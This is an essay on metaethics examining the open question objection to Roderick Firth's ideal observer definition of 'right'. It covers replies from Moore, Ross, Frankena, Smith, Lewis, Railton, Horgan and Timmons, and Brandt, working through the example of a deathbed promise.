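# The open question objection to Firth's ideal observer theory

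## Firth's definition of "right" and the question it leaves open

Ideal observer theory is the view that an act is right or wrong because of how a hypothetical judge would react to it. The judge knows all the facts, favours nobody, and can vividly picture what each person affected would go through. The American philosopher Roderick Firth gave the theory its best-known statement in his 1952 article "Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer". He offered it as an analysis, an account in non-ethical words of what people mean by ethical ones.

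According to the open question objection, no account of this kind can capture what "right" means, since a person can grant that an ideal observer would approve of an act and still sensibly ask whether the act is right. Philosophers adapted the objection from G. E. Moore's *Principia Ethica* (1903), which appeared half a century before Firth's theory and mostly concerns "good" rather than "right".

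### Moore's test

Moore thought that earlier moral philosophers had gone wrong by trying to define "good" as some natural property, roughly the kind of property the sciences study, such as being pleasant or being highly evolved. If "good" just means some natural property N, then "this is N, but is it good?" is the same question as "this is N, but is it N?", which nobody who understood the first clause would have reason to ask. Yet people do ask whether something that is N is good, and the question makes sense. In "The Subject-Matter of Ethics", the opening chapter of *Principia Ethica*, Moore points out that someone who wonders whether pleasure is good is not wondering whether pleasure is pleasant. Such a question is open, meaning that a person who fully understands its words can still sensibly ask it.

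The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* (2005) distinguishes two forms of the argument. If "good" meant "pleasant", the statement "pleasure is good" would be no more informative than "pleasure is pleasure", and "this is pleasant but not good" would contradict itself, as "he is a bachelor and has a wife" does. Most people find the first statement informative and the second consistent, even if it is false.

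Moore's familiar example is pleasure, but another of his examples is much closer to Firth's definition because it defines "good" by an attitude. On this definition, to be good is to be something we desire to desire. Moore grants that this looks plausible at first, then asks whether it is good to desire to desire A. This question is perfectly intelligible and asks about the desire exactly what we earlier asked about A. If we substitute the definition for "good", however, the question becomes whether we desire to desire to desire to desire A, and nobody who asked the original question meant anything so complicated. Moore also includes "approved" in a short list of things a person is not asking about when asking whether something is good.

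The test bears only on whether two expressions have the same meaning, and it leaves open that the two properties always go together. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Naturalism* explains, it could still turn out that a thing is good if and only if it conduces to welfare. That would be a substantive discovery about which things are good, rather than about what the word "good" means.

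Moore applied the open question test to "good", but in 1903 he thought "right" could be defined. Darwall (2003), in *Moore, Normativity, and Intrinsic Value*, quotes the passage in which Moore declares it obvious that to call conduct right is to assert that it will bring about more good, or less evil, than anything else the agent could do. In 1904 Bertrand Russell applied Moore's test to this definition. He observed that someone who tells us we ought to do what produces the most good is not merely telling us that what produces the most good produces the most good. Moore conceded the point, and in later work he treated "ought" as a separate notion. Applying the test to "right" therefore extends Moore's original use of it, but follows Russell's early precedent.

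### What Firth proposed

On Firth's analysis, to apply an ethical word to x is to claim that any ideal observer would react to x in a certain way under certain conditions. This is a schema, with the reaction and the conditions left to be specified. For "right", the reaction is some form of approval, shortened here to "approve". An ideal observer is anyone who has six particular traits, which Firth identified by examining what we already count as qualifications in a judge of moral questions.

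Two of the traits concern what the observer knows and imagines. The observer is omniscient about non-ethical facts, because ignorance is one of the most common reasons for rejecting a moral opinion, including our own past opinions. Firth can't require knowledge of only the relevant facts, because on his theory a fact is relevant to an act's rightness if and only if knowing it would make a difference to an ideal observer's reaction. Using "relevant" to describe the observer would therefore make the definition circular. The restriction to non-ethical facts avoids a more obvious circularity. Taliaferro (2005) writes in *Ideal Observer Theories of Ethics* that the theory has to be more informative than the claim that an act is right if and only if a being who knows all the moral facts would approve of it. The observer is also omnipercipient, which is Firth's word for being able to imagine all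 the facts vividly and at once, including what each person affected would experience. Firth wanted to rule out an observer who knows that a famine killed a million people but hardly registers it.

Two more traits secure impartiality. A disinterested observer has no stake in how things go for any particular person or group as such, and so no wish that *my* child or *my* country should do well. A dispassionate observer is free of the corresponding emotions toward particular individuals, such as jealousy or personal hatred. Firth also required the observer to be consistent, reacting in the same way to the same act on every occasion. Finally, the observer is otherwise normal. This trait matters because a calm, all-knowing being with nothing recognisably human about it might not react to cruelty at all. Firth said that any plausible description of such an observer would be "a partial description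 of God", a remark Ben-Moshe quotes in *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory* as a sign that Firth had idealized too far.

Nobody has these traits, and the definition doesn't require anyone to. Firth called his analysis dispositional because it makes "x is right" a claim about how any ideal observer would react, and that claim can be true even if no ideal observers exist. Similarly, a vase can be fragile even if nobody ever drops it, because calling it fragile is a claim about what would happen if someone did.

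Firth gave his theory four other labels. It is absolutist because its formula contains no "I", "here" or "now", so the truth of an ethical statement doesn't depend on the speaker. If "x is right" meant "I approve of x", two people who seemed to disagree could both be speaking truly about themselves. On Firth's account they contradict each other, and *Absolutist-Dispositional Meta-Ethics and Genuine Moral Disagreement* (2022) defends the theory on this ground. It is objectivist in the sense that an ethical statement could be true even if no minds existed. (Richard Brandt, writing in 1959, called a theory "subjectivist" if it held that an ethical assertion implies that somebody does or would take some attitude. Firth's theory is subjectivist in that sense, but the difference is only terminological.) It is relational because an act's rightness consists in its relation to a possible mind, not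 in a quality of the act alone. It is empirical if psychological terms suffice to describe both the observer's traits and the reaction, since a claim about rightness is then a claim about how a certain sort of mind would respond, and evidence could in principle bear on it.

The relational feature means that acts are right *because* ideal observers would favour them. Kawall (2006) makes this point in *On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories*, adding that the observers are not just excellent detectors of a rightness that already exists. If they were, the theory would leave "right" undefined, and Moore's test would have no definition to apply to.

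David Hume and Adam Smith had already used the general idea in the eighteenth century, when they appealed to the responses of well-placed spectators. In a 1944 essay, reprinted in the Aristotelian Society's *Methods in Ethics* (2015), C. D. Broad distinguished several ways of understanding such "moral sense" theories and asked how they bear on the content of moral judgements.

### The objection, run on a promise

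A woman promised a dying friend that she would give his savings to his yacht club. He has died, nobody else knows about the promise, and the local hospital is short of money, so she is thinking of giving the savings to the hospital instead. Suppose every ideal observer would approve of the gift to the hospital. These observers know about the promise, and they imagine as vividly as possible what it meant to the friend, what the money would do for the patients, and what breaking her word would be like for her. She accepts all of this and then asks whether giving the money to the hospital is right.

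The objection can be laid out in four steps.

1. Suppose that "right" means "such that any ideal observer would approve of it".
2. Then anyone who understands both expressions, and who grants that any ideal observer would approve of giving to the hospital, has already granted that giving to the hospital is right. To go on and ask whether it is right would be idle.
3. The woman understands both expressions and grants the approval, and her question is not idle.
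4. So "right" does not mean "such that any ideal observer would approve of it".

The reasoning is valid, so a defender of Firth has to deny step 2 or step 3. Step 3 is supported by our intuitions about language. Someone who asked "he is an unmarried man, but is he a bachelor?" would seem not to have understood what they had just said. The woman's question doesn't seem confused in that way, and she may be asking it because she gave her word. Moore's substitution argument also applies here. If she asks whether it is right to do what any ideal observer would approve of, Firth's definition turns her question into whether any ideal observer would approve of doing what any ideal observer would approve of. She could reasonably say that this isn't what she asked. Still, intuitions about language can be wrong, and step 2 assumes that competent speakers can tell when two expressions mean the same.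 Most replies that try to keep the definition start by challenging that assumption.

The objection is hard to attribute to any one critic. Taliaferro reports the charge that one may coherently claim that an ideal observer gets matters wrong, but names no one who made it. The objection is best treated as a standard extension of Moore's test, which any reader of *Principia* could make on first reading Firth's schema.

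The closest to a named predecessor is the Oxford philosopher W. D. Ross, who attacked definitions of rightness by people's reactions thirteen years before Firth's article. In *Naturalistic Definitions of ‘Right’*, a chapter of his *Foundations of Ethics* (1939), Ross considered two views: that "right" means "arouses approval in me", and that it means "arouses approval in most people". Several of his objections don't apply to Firth's definition. Ross complained that Brutus's killing of Caesar didn't become wrong when Ross began to disapprove of it, but a claim about what an ideal observer would feel doesn't become true at a particular time. He complained that the first view abolishes moral disagreement, but Firth's absolutism allows for such disagreement. He also asked whether William Wilberforce, in denouncing the slave trade, could have meant that most Englishmen disapproved of it. Wilberforce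 plainly could not, but he could have believed that most Englishmen were ill-informed and partial, and that a judge without those faults would have shared his disapproval.

Two of Ross's points survive it. The first is that moral approval presupposes the thought that the act is right, so that thought cannot consist in approval. Making the observer omniscient and calm doesn't help. If an ideal observer approves of the hospital gift *as right*, the definition of "right" uses the word it is meant to define, so Firth needs a reaction he can describe without it. The second point is that an obligation holds between an act and the person who has to perform it, whereas reaction theories describe how the act strikes a spectator. The woman wants to know what *she* must do with the money, but Firth's definition describes how someone else would feel. This second objection is only partly about meaning.

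### Two doubts that are not the objection

People often raise a similar-sounding objection that is really about knowledge, asking how anyone could find out what an omniscient being would approve of. Kawall collects several versions of it, including Geoffrey Sayre-McCord's claim that we cannot even begin to anticipate such a being's reactions. Kawall answers that we don't need to occupy the observer's standpoint to predict its verdicts, any more than we need echolocation to predict what a bat will do. That may be too hopeful about hard cases. But the promise example avoids this dispute by stipulating that the woman knows what the observers would approve of. Her question remains anyway, so it would remain even if Kawall were right.

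The other doubt concerns the list of traits. Rankin (2010), in *A Substantive Revision to Firth's Ideal Observer Theory*, argues that the judge should be passionate, since passion supplies a motive for acting and keeps ethical decisions within human reach. Others have questioned whether impartiality is desirable. In the yacht club case, one might suspect that a disinterested observer with no friends of its own is badly placed to weigh a promise made to a dying friend. Someone who asks "but is it right?" for this reason is proposing an amendment to the list, and may be satisfied if loyalty is added or disinterest is removed.

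Defenders of the objection hold that the open question returns after every amendment to Firth's list of traits, but some of the apparent openness in the promise case could come from a suspicion that he left a trait out. One can try to remove that suspicion by stipulating that the list is complete. If "complete" means that the observer has every trait needed to judge rightly, the question closes only because the description of the observer now contains the word "rightly". If the list stays in non-ethical terms, one can still ask whether an observer with exactly those traits approves of the right things. This argument is better than the single case because it gives a reason to expect the same result with lists nobody has yet written down, though it doesn't prove that every such list will fail.

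### Meaning and authority

The woman might be asking either of two questions. The question of meaning is whether "right" and "would be approved by any ideal observer" express the same thing. The four numbered steps address only this question. The question of authority is why an ideal observer's approval should settle what she does with the money.

Suppose linguists established beyond doubt that English speakers use "right" exactly as Firth described. The woman would have learned something about English, but she could still ask whether to give to the hospital, granting that she and everyone else call doing so "right". Clarke-Doane (2026), in *Comments on Williamson’s Good as Usual*, raises a similar "new open question" against Timothy Williamson's view that we know many mind-independent moral truths. Knowing, as a matter of fact, what we ought to do does not settle what to do. If mind-independent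 moral facts do not settle what to do, it is hard to see why facts about a hypothetical spectator would.

Even if Firth was mistaken about what "right" means in English, an ideal observer's approval might still be the standard to judge by. Taliaferro describes a moderate form of the theory that analyses the moral point of view rather than the word "right". Ben-Moshe likewise wants the spectator as a standard of correctness for moral judgements, much as Brandt used the idea in 1959. Because these theories make no claim about synonymy, steps 1 to 4 don't count against them. They still have to explain why the standard binds anyone. Ben-Moshe thinks Firth's version handles this badly, because the further the observer gets from human sensibility, the less clear it is why its decisions should bind or motivate us.

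Whether the observer's reactions bind a person is a different question from whether they motivate her. Taliaferro notes that a person making a moral judgement may have no interest in the reactions of some hypothetical observer. This is a point about psychology, and a defender can reply that people are also sometimes unmoved by excellent reasons. The question of authority is whether a person has any reason to follow the observer, and asking it requires an unambiguous "should". If the woman asks whether she *morally* should follow the observer, and moral words mean what Firth took them to mean, she is repeating the question of meaning, which Firth has answered. To raise the question of authority, she has to ask what she should do, all things considered.

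Darwall thinks the two questions are fundamentally connected. On his reading, Moore's arguments are plausible because ethical claims are normative: they purport to give us reasons. If we describe a goal without normative words, it is logically open whether we should pursue it, and doing what any ideal observer would approve of is such a goal. Darwall also denies that the observer's approval stands to action as truth stands to belief, as a defender of Firth might hope. He accepts that it would be odd to grant that a claim is true and then ask whether its truth has any bearing on what to believe, but he thinks reasons for action have to come from within the agent's own free reasoning. His account of that freedom draws on Kant and Fichte and is open to dispute. But if he is right that the open question gets its force from the normativity of ethical claims, then showing that "right" and Firth's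 formula mean the same would not by itself give the woman a reason to send the money to the hospital.

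## Replies that keep the definition: Firth and later theorists

Firth's definition doesn't require people who call an act right to have an omniscient spectator in mind. He drew the observer's traits from what we already do when we try to settle a moral question rationally: we check the facts, ask someone who has nothing to gain, and wait until we have calmed down. He used the same method when he left out love and compassion. He didn't think it would be a logical mistake to include them, but he doubted that they make someone a better judge, "however superior as a person" (quoted in Campbell 2018, *The Benevolent Ideal Observer Theory*). Whatever they add to a person's judgement comes from the knowledge and disinterestedness that tend to accompany them, and those were already on his list.

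This method suggests a reply to the open question objection, whether or not Firth would have put it this way. People can follow a rule without being able to state it. English speakers say "a big red ball" and not "a red big ball", but few could state the rule, and someone hearing it for the first time might well doubt it. If the observer's traits are implicit in how we correct our moral opinions, the woman with her dead friend's savings could be using "right" in exactly Firth's sense and still find his formula strange. Her question would then be evidence that the definition is not obvious, but it could still be true.

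### Does the test assume its conclusion?

In a 1939 article in *Mind*, William Frankena accused Moore of begging the question. Moore had charged his opponents with the fallacy of confusing goodness with some other property. But they can only confuse two properties if there are two, and someone who defines "good" as "pleasant" believes there is only one. Moore therefore has to show that the definition is false before he can call it a fallacy. A defender of Firth can make the same reply to the woman's question. Anyone who insists that it isn't idle is insisting that "right" and "would be approved by any ideal observer" differ in meaning, which Firth denies.

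Frankena's charge is stronger against the accusation of fallacy than against the open question test. Competent speakers' reactions to a question are evidence about what their words mean, and a critic may cite that evidence even if the other side would rather explain it away. Nuccetelli and Seay, in *Does Analytical Moral Naturalism Rest on a Mistake?*, complain that Frankena and others judged the accusation in isolation from the open question argument that was meant to support it. Prior, in *The Naturalistic Fallacy*, credits Moore only with exposing an inconsistency in some naturalists, which falls short of a refutation. It is inconsistent to make "pleasure is good" true by definition and then present it as an important discovery about how to live. Firth would be guilty of this only if he offered "it is right to do what any ideal observer would approve of" as a moral discovery as well as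 a definition.

The paradox of analysis is a more serious problem for Moore's test. If an analysis is correct, the two expressions are equivalent, so a competent speaker should learn nothing from it. No analysis could then be both correct and informative. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith blamed the paradox on a mistaken view of what analysis is. Philosophers have argued at length about how to analyse "knowledge" and "intentional action", so it is an open question whether any given proposal succeeds, but that alone can't show that they all fail.

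Smith holds that acquiring a concept means acquiring dispositions to make certain inferences and judgements, and that an analysis tries to spell those dispositions out. Eriksson and Francén (2024), in *Platitudes and Opacity*, find this account appealing because it separates knowing how to use a word from knowing that a certain description captures its use. For example, someone who has talked about chairs all her life may be unsure whether a chair must have legs, because she has never considered legless cases.

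Nuccetelli and Seay accept that a correct analysis can be unobvious, but still think the objector has the stronger case. On their version of the test, I ask myself what I mean by "right" and whether it is the same as what I mean by the proposed replacement, and I find that I doubt it. I reach this doubt without investigating the world, and people ordinarily have special authority about the contents of their own thoughts. Similar doubts arise for one candidate after another. Their worked example is "maximizes pleasure", but they also mention F. C. Sharp, whose 1928 definition of "right" as "desired when looked at from an impersonal point of view" is close to Firth's. They present this as a plausibility argument and grant that such doubts are sometimes mistaken. But they think that anyone who proposes a definition must now give a reason to set the doubts aside, that "correct analyses can be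 unobvious" is not such a reason, and that the definer, rather than the objector, is begging the question.

Their appeal to self-knowledge is the weak point. I may have special authority about what I am thinking but none about whether two of my thoughts would turn out to be the same once fully spelled out. The woman who is unsure about legs, for example, still knows that she is thinking about chairs.

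The persistence of the doubt is better evidence for the objector. Someone may doubt that a first cousin once removed is either a cousin's child or a parent's cousin, but a few minutes with a family tree will settle the matter. With Firth's definition, a reader can consider case after case in which ideal observers approve, agree each time that the act is right, and still think that the approval and the rightness are different things. This isn't decisive, since doubts about every analysis of "knowledge" have also survived a great deal of reflection, and one of those analyses may be correct, but a defender of Firth still has to explain why the doubt persists.

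### Which traits can the observer have?

One way to answer the open question objection is to describe a better observer. In *Virtue Theory and Ideal Observers*, Kawall proposes that an act is right if and only if an unimpaired, fully informed, virtuous observer would deem it right. He was repairing the common view in virtue ethics that the right act is whatever a virtuous person would do in the circumstances. Virtuous people can act badly under strain or through ignorance, so Kawall requires the observer to be unimpaired and fully informed.

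If we grant that such an observer would deem the gift to the hospital right, it is hard to still wonder whether it is right. But the definition now contains two ethical expressions, "deem right" and "virtuous". The first may be harmless, since Kawall says that it stands for a certain form of approval, though he then has to describe that approval without using "right". The second is a bigger problem, because if being virtuous includes judging rightly, the definition is circular. Kawall acknowledges that his proposal needs an independent account of the virtues.

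His best defence is that virtue is more basic than rightness or goodness. Kawall (2009), in *In Defense of the Primacy of the Virtues*, defends theories that explain rightness and goodness through the virtues. We seem able to recognise compassion and honesty, and to pick out exemplary people, before we have any theory of right action. One of his examples is Dorothy Day, who co-founded the Catholic Worker movement and opened a house for people left homeless by the Depression. If we can understand virtue in this way, the definition is informative and explains one ethical notion by another, as Moore did when he defined "right" in terms of "good". Kawall adds that a compassionate observer would be sensitive to the friendships of the people involved. This helps answer the suspicion that Firth's observer, having no friends, would weigh a deathbed promise badly.

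The more independent the account of virtue is, the less it closes the question. If we identify compassion and honesty without mentioning right action, we have no guarantee that a compassionate and honest observer approves only of right acts. Compassion for the patients and fidelity to the friend favor different acts, and the woman could know which virtue prevailed in the observer and still ask whether it should have. If the account of virtue does guarantee correct verdicts, the definition is circular again.

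Campbell looks for a way between these options by making the observer benevolent. He defines benevolence as caring, impartially and for its own sake, about the welfare of conscious creatures, so no ethical word appears in the definition. He is responding partly to Richard Henson, who complained in 1956 that nothing in Firth's list ensures that the observer would rather people were happy than unhappy. Firth's phrase "otherwise normal" helps only while normal people have that preference, and if some accident left only sadists and psychopaths alive, they would be normal. Benevolence removes this worry but leads Campbell to a form of utilitarianism. Anyone who thinks that a promise can outweigh a gain in welfare can easily ask whether an act that a benevolent observer approves of is right.

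Another objection is that the way we choose the observer's traits is circular, even when the finished definition is not. Campbell quotes Harrison, who in 1971 compared this to "rigging the election" because we pick the traits we already approve of, and redefine the observer if it does not share our opinions. Campbell replies that this would be fatal if the facts about value were fixed independently of anyone's responses, but that there is nothing wrong with letting our existing moral beliefs guide us towards a theory. But he makes this reply on behalf of people proposing a new concept, while Firth was trying to describe the one we have.

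Firth can say that he chose traits by asking what makes someone a good judge, without checking the verdicts. I doubt this is enough.

If we trust calm judges only because they have tended to get things right, then we already have the notion of getting things right that the definition was supposed to supply.

### Lewis and Smith: true but not obvious

Idealized-response theories hold that value or rightness consists in how someone would respond under improved conditions. David Lewis and Michael Smith both defended such theories as analyses, but replaced Firth's ideal observer with improved versions of ourselves.

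In "Dispositional Theories of Value" (1989), Lewis proposed that something is a value if and only if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. To value something, for Lewis, is to desire to desire it, and conditions are ideal when we imagine the thing as fully as possible. Moore had attacked the same definition without the condition about imagination. Lewis thought such a claim could be true in virtue of meaning without being obviously so.

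Lewis's theory concerns value in general, and it doesn't require the person imagining to be impartial. It also contains the word "we", which Firth avoids in his formula, so what counts as a value depends on what the speaker and people like the speaker are disposed to desire. In a passage that Campbell quotes, Lewis admits that we might have been disposed to value "seasickness and petty sleaze", and that it would then have been true for us to call them values. He called this contingency the only disturbing thing about the theory. A defender can tie the word "value" to the dispositions we actually have, so that seasickness stays bad even in a world where everyone wants to want it. But people in that world could tie the word to their own dispositions by the same method. The contingency also gives the objector a new open question, since one can grant that we would have valued seasickness and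 still ask whether it would have been good.

Smith's 1994 theory starts from what an agent would want if fully rational. My fully rational self has all the relevant true beliefs and no false ones, and its desires are coherent and unified. It acts as an adviser, so what matters is what it would want me to do in my actual situation, with my actual weaknesses, and not what it would do itself. This gives Smith an advantage over Firth on the question of authority. The woman can ask why she should care how a spectator feels, but it is harder for her to dismiss what she herself would want if she were better informed and thinking clearly.

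The drawback is that different people might get different advice. To keep morality objective, Smith required every possible fully rational being to converge on the same desires. Firth needs agreement too, because an act is right on his view only if every ideal observer would approve of it. But his observers already have a good deal in common, since they are impartial and otherwise normal, whereas Smith had to derive agreement from rationality alone.

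Frank Jackson (2024), in *The Moral Problem: A Correction to the Key Thought*, raises a different difficulty. In his example, Jane is treating a patient whose illness is serious but won't kill him. She is almost certain that one of drugs A and C would cure him completely and the other would kill him, but she can't find out which. Drug B would very probably cure him partly. In fact A is the cure, so a fully informed adviser would want her to give A. Jackson thinks she ought to give B, because it is wrong to take unjustified risks with people's lives even if no harm results.

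The case seems to apply to Firth's theory too, because his omniscient observer also knows that A is the cure. Kawall suggests that the observer, who knows how little Jane knows, can approve of B as the *justified* choice while A remains the *right* one. Jackson rejects the similar suggestion that "ought" has two senses here, because people who argue about the case think they are disagreeing about ethics, and if the word had two senses they would have nothing to disagree about.

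In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) still accepts a dispositional theory of value but says that his earlier argument for convergence failed. He imagines two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, who each examine the other's premises and find satisfactory grounds for rejecting them. One ends up a utilitarian and the other a contractualist. To say which is the ideal reasoner, we would have to know whose premises were credible. The obvious test is whether the premises lead to knowledge of what is desirable, but convergence was supposed to establish that there are facts about what is desirable. In 1994 Smith had blamed failures to converge on group-think or intellectual arrogance. He now concedes that he couldn't identify either without assuming which desires ideal reasoners would share.

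He has also become less committed to the claim about meaning. In 1994 he held that philosophers who analysed moral concepts differently must be wrong about their own concepts. He now allows that ordinary moral thinking may be more varied than he imagined. He instead recommends his moral concepts because they are available to anyone who grasps the basic structure of a world that contains agents.

His new argument begins with the idea that agents, like parasites, are a kind with its own standard of success. A good parasite is good at living off its host, and an ideal agent reliably does what it has most reason to do. An agent's success is fragile if its later desires conflict with its earlier ones, or if other agents get in its way. Smith argues that ideal agents must therefore want everyone to have the capacities that agency requires, and must want not to interfere with anyone's use of them.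 All possible ideal agents share these two desires, which restores a limited form of convergence. He defers the argument that this is the best conception of an ideal agent, and says the weights of the resulting reasons are extremely vague. The woman may therefore learn that she has reason to help the patients and reason to respect her friend's wishes without learning which reason is stronger.

If Smith is right, it matters less whether "right" and his formula mean the same, but the question of authority remains. Nobody thinks that the standard for parasites gives anyone a reason to be a good parasite. Agency is different because a person who asks what to do is already an agent and can't opt out while asking. But someone who accepts everything Smith says about agents as a kind could still sensibly ask whether that is enough to give her a reason to be a *good* agent.

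### Rightness as a discovery

Peter Railton's "Moral Realism" (1986) gives up the claim to synonymy. "Water" and "H2O" don't mean the same, and people once had good reason to ask whether water was H2O, yet water is H2O. Rightness may likewise be identical to some natural property, even though reflecting on the word "right" would never reveal it.

Railton identifies a person's good with what a fully informed and clear-thinking version of that person would want the actual person to want. His example is Lonnie, a traveller who craves milk but is dehydrated. An informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear liquids, which would do him more good. As in Smith's theory, the judge is an improved version of the agent. Railton is closer to Firth on moral rightness, because he appeals to what it would be rational to approve of if everyone's interests counted equally and the information were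 full and vivid.

*'Good' On Twin Earth* (Sayre-McCord 1997) sets out the theory of reference that naturalists often use to support this strategy. "Water" refers to whatever kind of stuff has, in the appropriate way, caused us to use the word as we do, even if most of our beliefs about that stuff are false. If "good" works in the same way, it refers to whatever natural property regulates our use of "good", and we might need to investigate to find out which. A follower of Firth could say this about "right" and ideal approval, but would have to explain how ideal approval can causally regulate our use of "right" when no ideal observer has ever reacted to anything. It can do so only through the features of acts that would win the approval.

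Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons devised the Moral Twin Earth thought experiment against this theory of reference. It adapts Hilary Putnam's case of a distant planet whose lakes and rivers contain a liquid that looks like water but has a different chemical structure. The inhabitants use "water" to talk about their liquid and we use it to talk about ours, so we aren't disagreeing with them. Horgan and Timmons imagine a planet where people use "good" and "right", as we do, to recommend, praise and blame. If pleasure regulates our use of "good" and being the object of a desired desire regulates theirs, the causal theory implies that our word and theirs refer to different properties, and that we are talking past one another. Yet most people who consider the case think that we disagree with them about what is good.

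Horgan and Timmons turn this into a revised open question. Even if pleasure is what regulates our use of "good", it still seems sensible to ask whether pleasure is good. They say that competent speakers would treat the matching question about water and H2O as closed. Sayre-McCord thinks this claim is misleading, because the causal theory is a hypothesis about how words refer, and a person can speak perfect English without knowing whether it is true. This objection weakens the revised question, but the intuition that people on the two planets disagree remains.

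Brooks (2019), in *General Arguments against Ethical Naturalism*, suggests that people might genuinely disagree even though their claims are logically consistent, or that we might be able to explain that intuition away. Brooks also argues that every major metaethical theory has to deal with such cases, so it would be unfair to count them against naturalists alone.

Sayre-McCord replies that moral words refer to *moral* kinds. We rely on chemists to tell us which samples count as the same stuff as water, but we rely on what we take to be the best moral theory, rather than on any science, to tell us which acts count as the same with respect to justice. People on the two planets can therefore mean the same thing by "good" even if different natural properties guide them, as long as both are responding to things that are in fact good. If a community applied "justice" only to whatever conformed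 to its existing rules, and those rules were not even roughly just, we would conclude that its members were talking about social approval.

This makes good sense of the disagreement, but it makes the comparison with water much less attractive to a naturalist. If the best moral theory determines which kind "right" picks out, neither chemistry nor psychology can establish that rightness is what any ideal observer would approve of. A defender of Firth would have to argue for the identity on moral grounds, against people who think that some promises are binding no matter how an ideal observer feels about them.

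## Brandt's replacement of the ordinary question

Richard Brandt began with a theory close to Firth's but came to think that moral philosophers shouldn't base their theories on the ordinary meaning of "right". He proposed replacing the question of which acts are right with clearer questions about what people would choose or support if they knew the facts. If this replacement succeeds, moral philosophy no longer depends on a definition like Firth's, so it hardly matters whether the open question objection defeats his definition.

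### From Firth's observer to a method

In 1955 Brandt published a short discussion of Firth's theory that opened with a list of seven merits, which Kawall quotes in full. Among other things, Brandt credits the theory with explaining how two people can agree about the nature of an act and still disagree about whether it is right, why sympathy properly enters into moral thinking, and why we want advice from people who are knowledgeable and impartial. He also credits it with improving on the emotive theory, which holds that moral statements express attitudes rather than report facts, because it allows for people whose moral judgements don't match their feelings.

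Some of these merits don't depend on Firth's claim about meaning. Any theory on which partiality leads people into moral mistakes would give us good reason to consult an impartial friend.

Brandt criticized Firth's description of the observer. He wanted the observer to be fully informed about the case rather than omniscient, and Ben-Moshe cites him for the worry that we can't know how a being as remote as an omniscient observer would react. Firth replied in the same volume of the journal and kept omniscience, and Brandt added two pages of comments. The dispute doesn't affect the open question objection, because the woman with her dead friend's savings already grants that the observer would approve.

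In his textbook *Ethical Theory* (1959), Brandt gave a definition similar to Firth's, on which "x is better than y" means that anyone who was fully informed, vividly imaginative, impartial, calm and otherwise normal would prefer x to y. Moore's test applies to this definition as easily as to Firth's. But Brandt mainly used these conditions as a standard for telling correct moral judgements from incorrect ones, which he called the "Qualified Attitude Method". If a man condemns his neighbour but would stop once he calmed down, his judgement fails this standard regardless of what "wrong" means. Ben-Moshe, citing Thomas Carson, contrasts this use of the conditions with Firth's interest in meaning.

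### The case against ordinary meanings

Brandt (1963) went further in *Moral Philosophy and The Analysis of Language*, a lecture at the University of Kansas. He thought it far too optimistic to begin ethics by finding out what moral words mean. Many philosophers thought ethics had to begin this way, because we can't answer a question properly until we understand it. One of Brandt's targets is the philosopher who takes it as guaranteed that an act is right if an impartial, informed and normal judge would approve of it, a view very close to the one Brandt himself had proposed four years earlier.

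Brandt's first complaint is that most people have no definite meaning in mind when they use "good" or "obligatory" on serious occasions, although they do when they use "bachelor". Asked whether slavery must be wrong because it is unjust, even where it would benefit the society, they may have plenty to say but no definition to consult. The woman's doubt about Firth's formula is then poor evidence that "right" means something else, because she has no definite meaning to compare the formula with. But this is just as bad for Firth, who needs "right" to have a definite meaning.

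A defender of Firth can answer that the meaning is implicit in how people settle moral questions. Brandt replies that nobody can use such a meaning to correct anyone. We would have to work it out from the person's own principles and ways of reasoning, so if it conflicted with them, we would naturally conclude that we had got it wrong. If a man settles every moral question by asking what is good for his family, and doesn't care what disinterested people think, his habits give us no reason to think he means by "right" what Firth means, so we can't accuse him of misusing the word.

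Speakers may also differ from one another in their moral concepts. Brandt imagines a believer who says that for an act to be obligatory is for God's will to require it, and who prays or searches Scripture to find out his duty. Philosophers standardly refute him by asking whether it is true by definition that any act God wills is right, a method Brandt thinks may go back to Plato. The believer nearly always says that it isn't, and so seems to admit that he has misdescribed his own concept. This is the open question test with God in place of the ideal observer. Brandt doesn't see why the believer has to give that answer. If he does, it proves at most that he is confused, not that he has the same moral concepts as Bertrand Russell.

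That seems fair to a single believer, but if almost all believers give the same answer, as Brandt allows, confusion is a less convincing explanation. Even if the argument works, it does little to help Firth. Brandt's other example is an unruly schoolboy who says that "wrong" means likely to get you into trouble with the law, your father or the school. If the boy and the believer both mean what they say they mean, neither is talking about ideal observers, and when they argue about stealing they may not contradict each other, although Firth designed his definition to ensure that they would.

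Brandt also thinks that ordinary moral language is flawed. Someone who says "it would be wrong to do that" usually means that sound principles forbid the act. Someone who says "it was wrong of him to do that" may be condemning a person for a defect of character. English uses "wrong" for both, and Brandt blames this ambiguity for the argument that anyone who does what he sincerely thinks is his duty always does the right thing. An accurate account of how people use the word would reproduce the confusion.

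### A rational choice and a better one

Brandt calls a choice or attitude rational for a person if the person would adopt it in a normal frame of mind, with all the available relevant knowledge vividly in view and no mistakes in logic. Unlike the 1959 definition, this one does not require impartiality. When Brandt turns to morality, he adds a related but weaker condition, a normal degree of concern for others. In place of "what is my duty?", he suggests asking which rules a rational person with that concern would want to see written into people's consciences. He thinks it at least arguable that this captures everything clear and important in the old question.

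Brandt thinks informed people would agree on some things, because an attitude can be free of contradiction and still be causally impossible for someone who knows the facts and has had a normal life. His example comes from Henry Sidgwick, who thought it irrational to prefer a smaller good to a larger one just because the smaller one comes sooner. The date of an experience doesn't change what it is like. Brandt argues that someone who vividly grasped this, and that the experience would be their own either way, could not prefer it for its date alone. In *Richard Brandt A Theory of the Good and the Right*, a review of Brandt's later book, however, McDonald (1982) suggests that rational people may differ so much that we can't assume even that ignoring one's future desires is irrational.

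The new question's main supposed advantage is that its answer leaves nothing further to ask. A person who knows that something is her duty can still ask whether it is reasonable to do it, for instance when it would require a great sacrifice. But if she knows what she would choose with all the relevant facts vividly in mind, Brandt says, there is no further question whether that choice is reasonable. Brandt thus uses Moore's open question test against the ordinary question about duty.

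Brandt defends this with an example about a concert. Suppose a man prefers one orchestral programme to another, and knows every fact that might affect his preference. Someone tells him that the opposite preference would be better. Brandt allows that this might be true, because how people use "better" is an empirical matter, and it is logically possible that the word in its ordinary sense applies to the preference the man doesn't have. But he asks why the man should change his preference to fit that usage.

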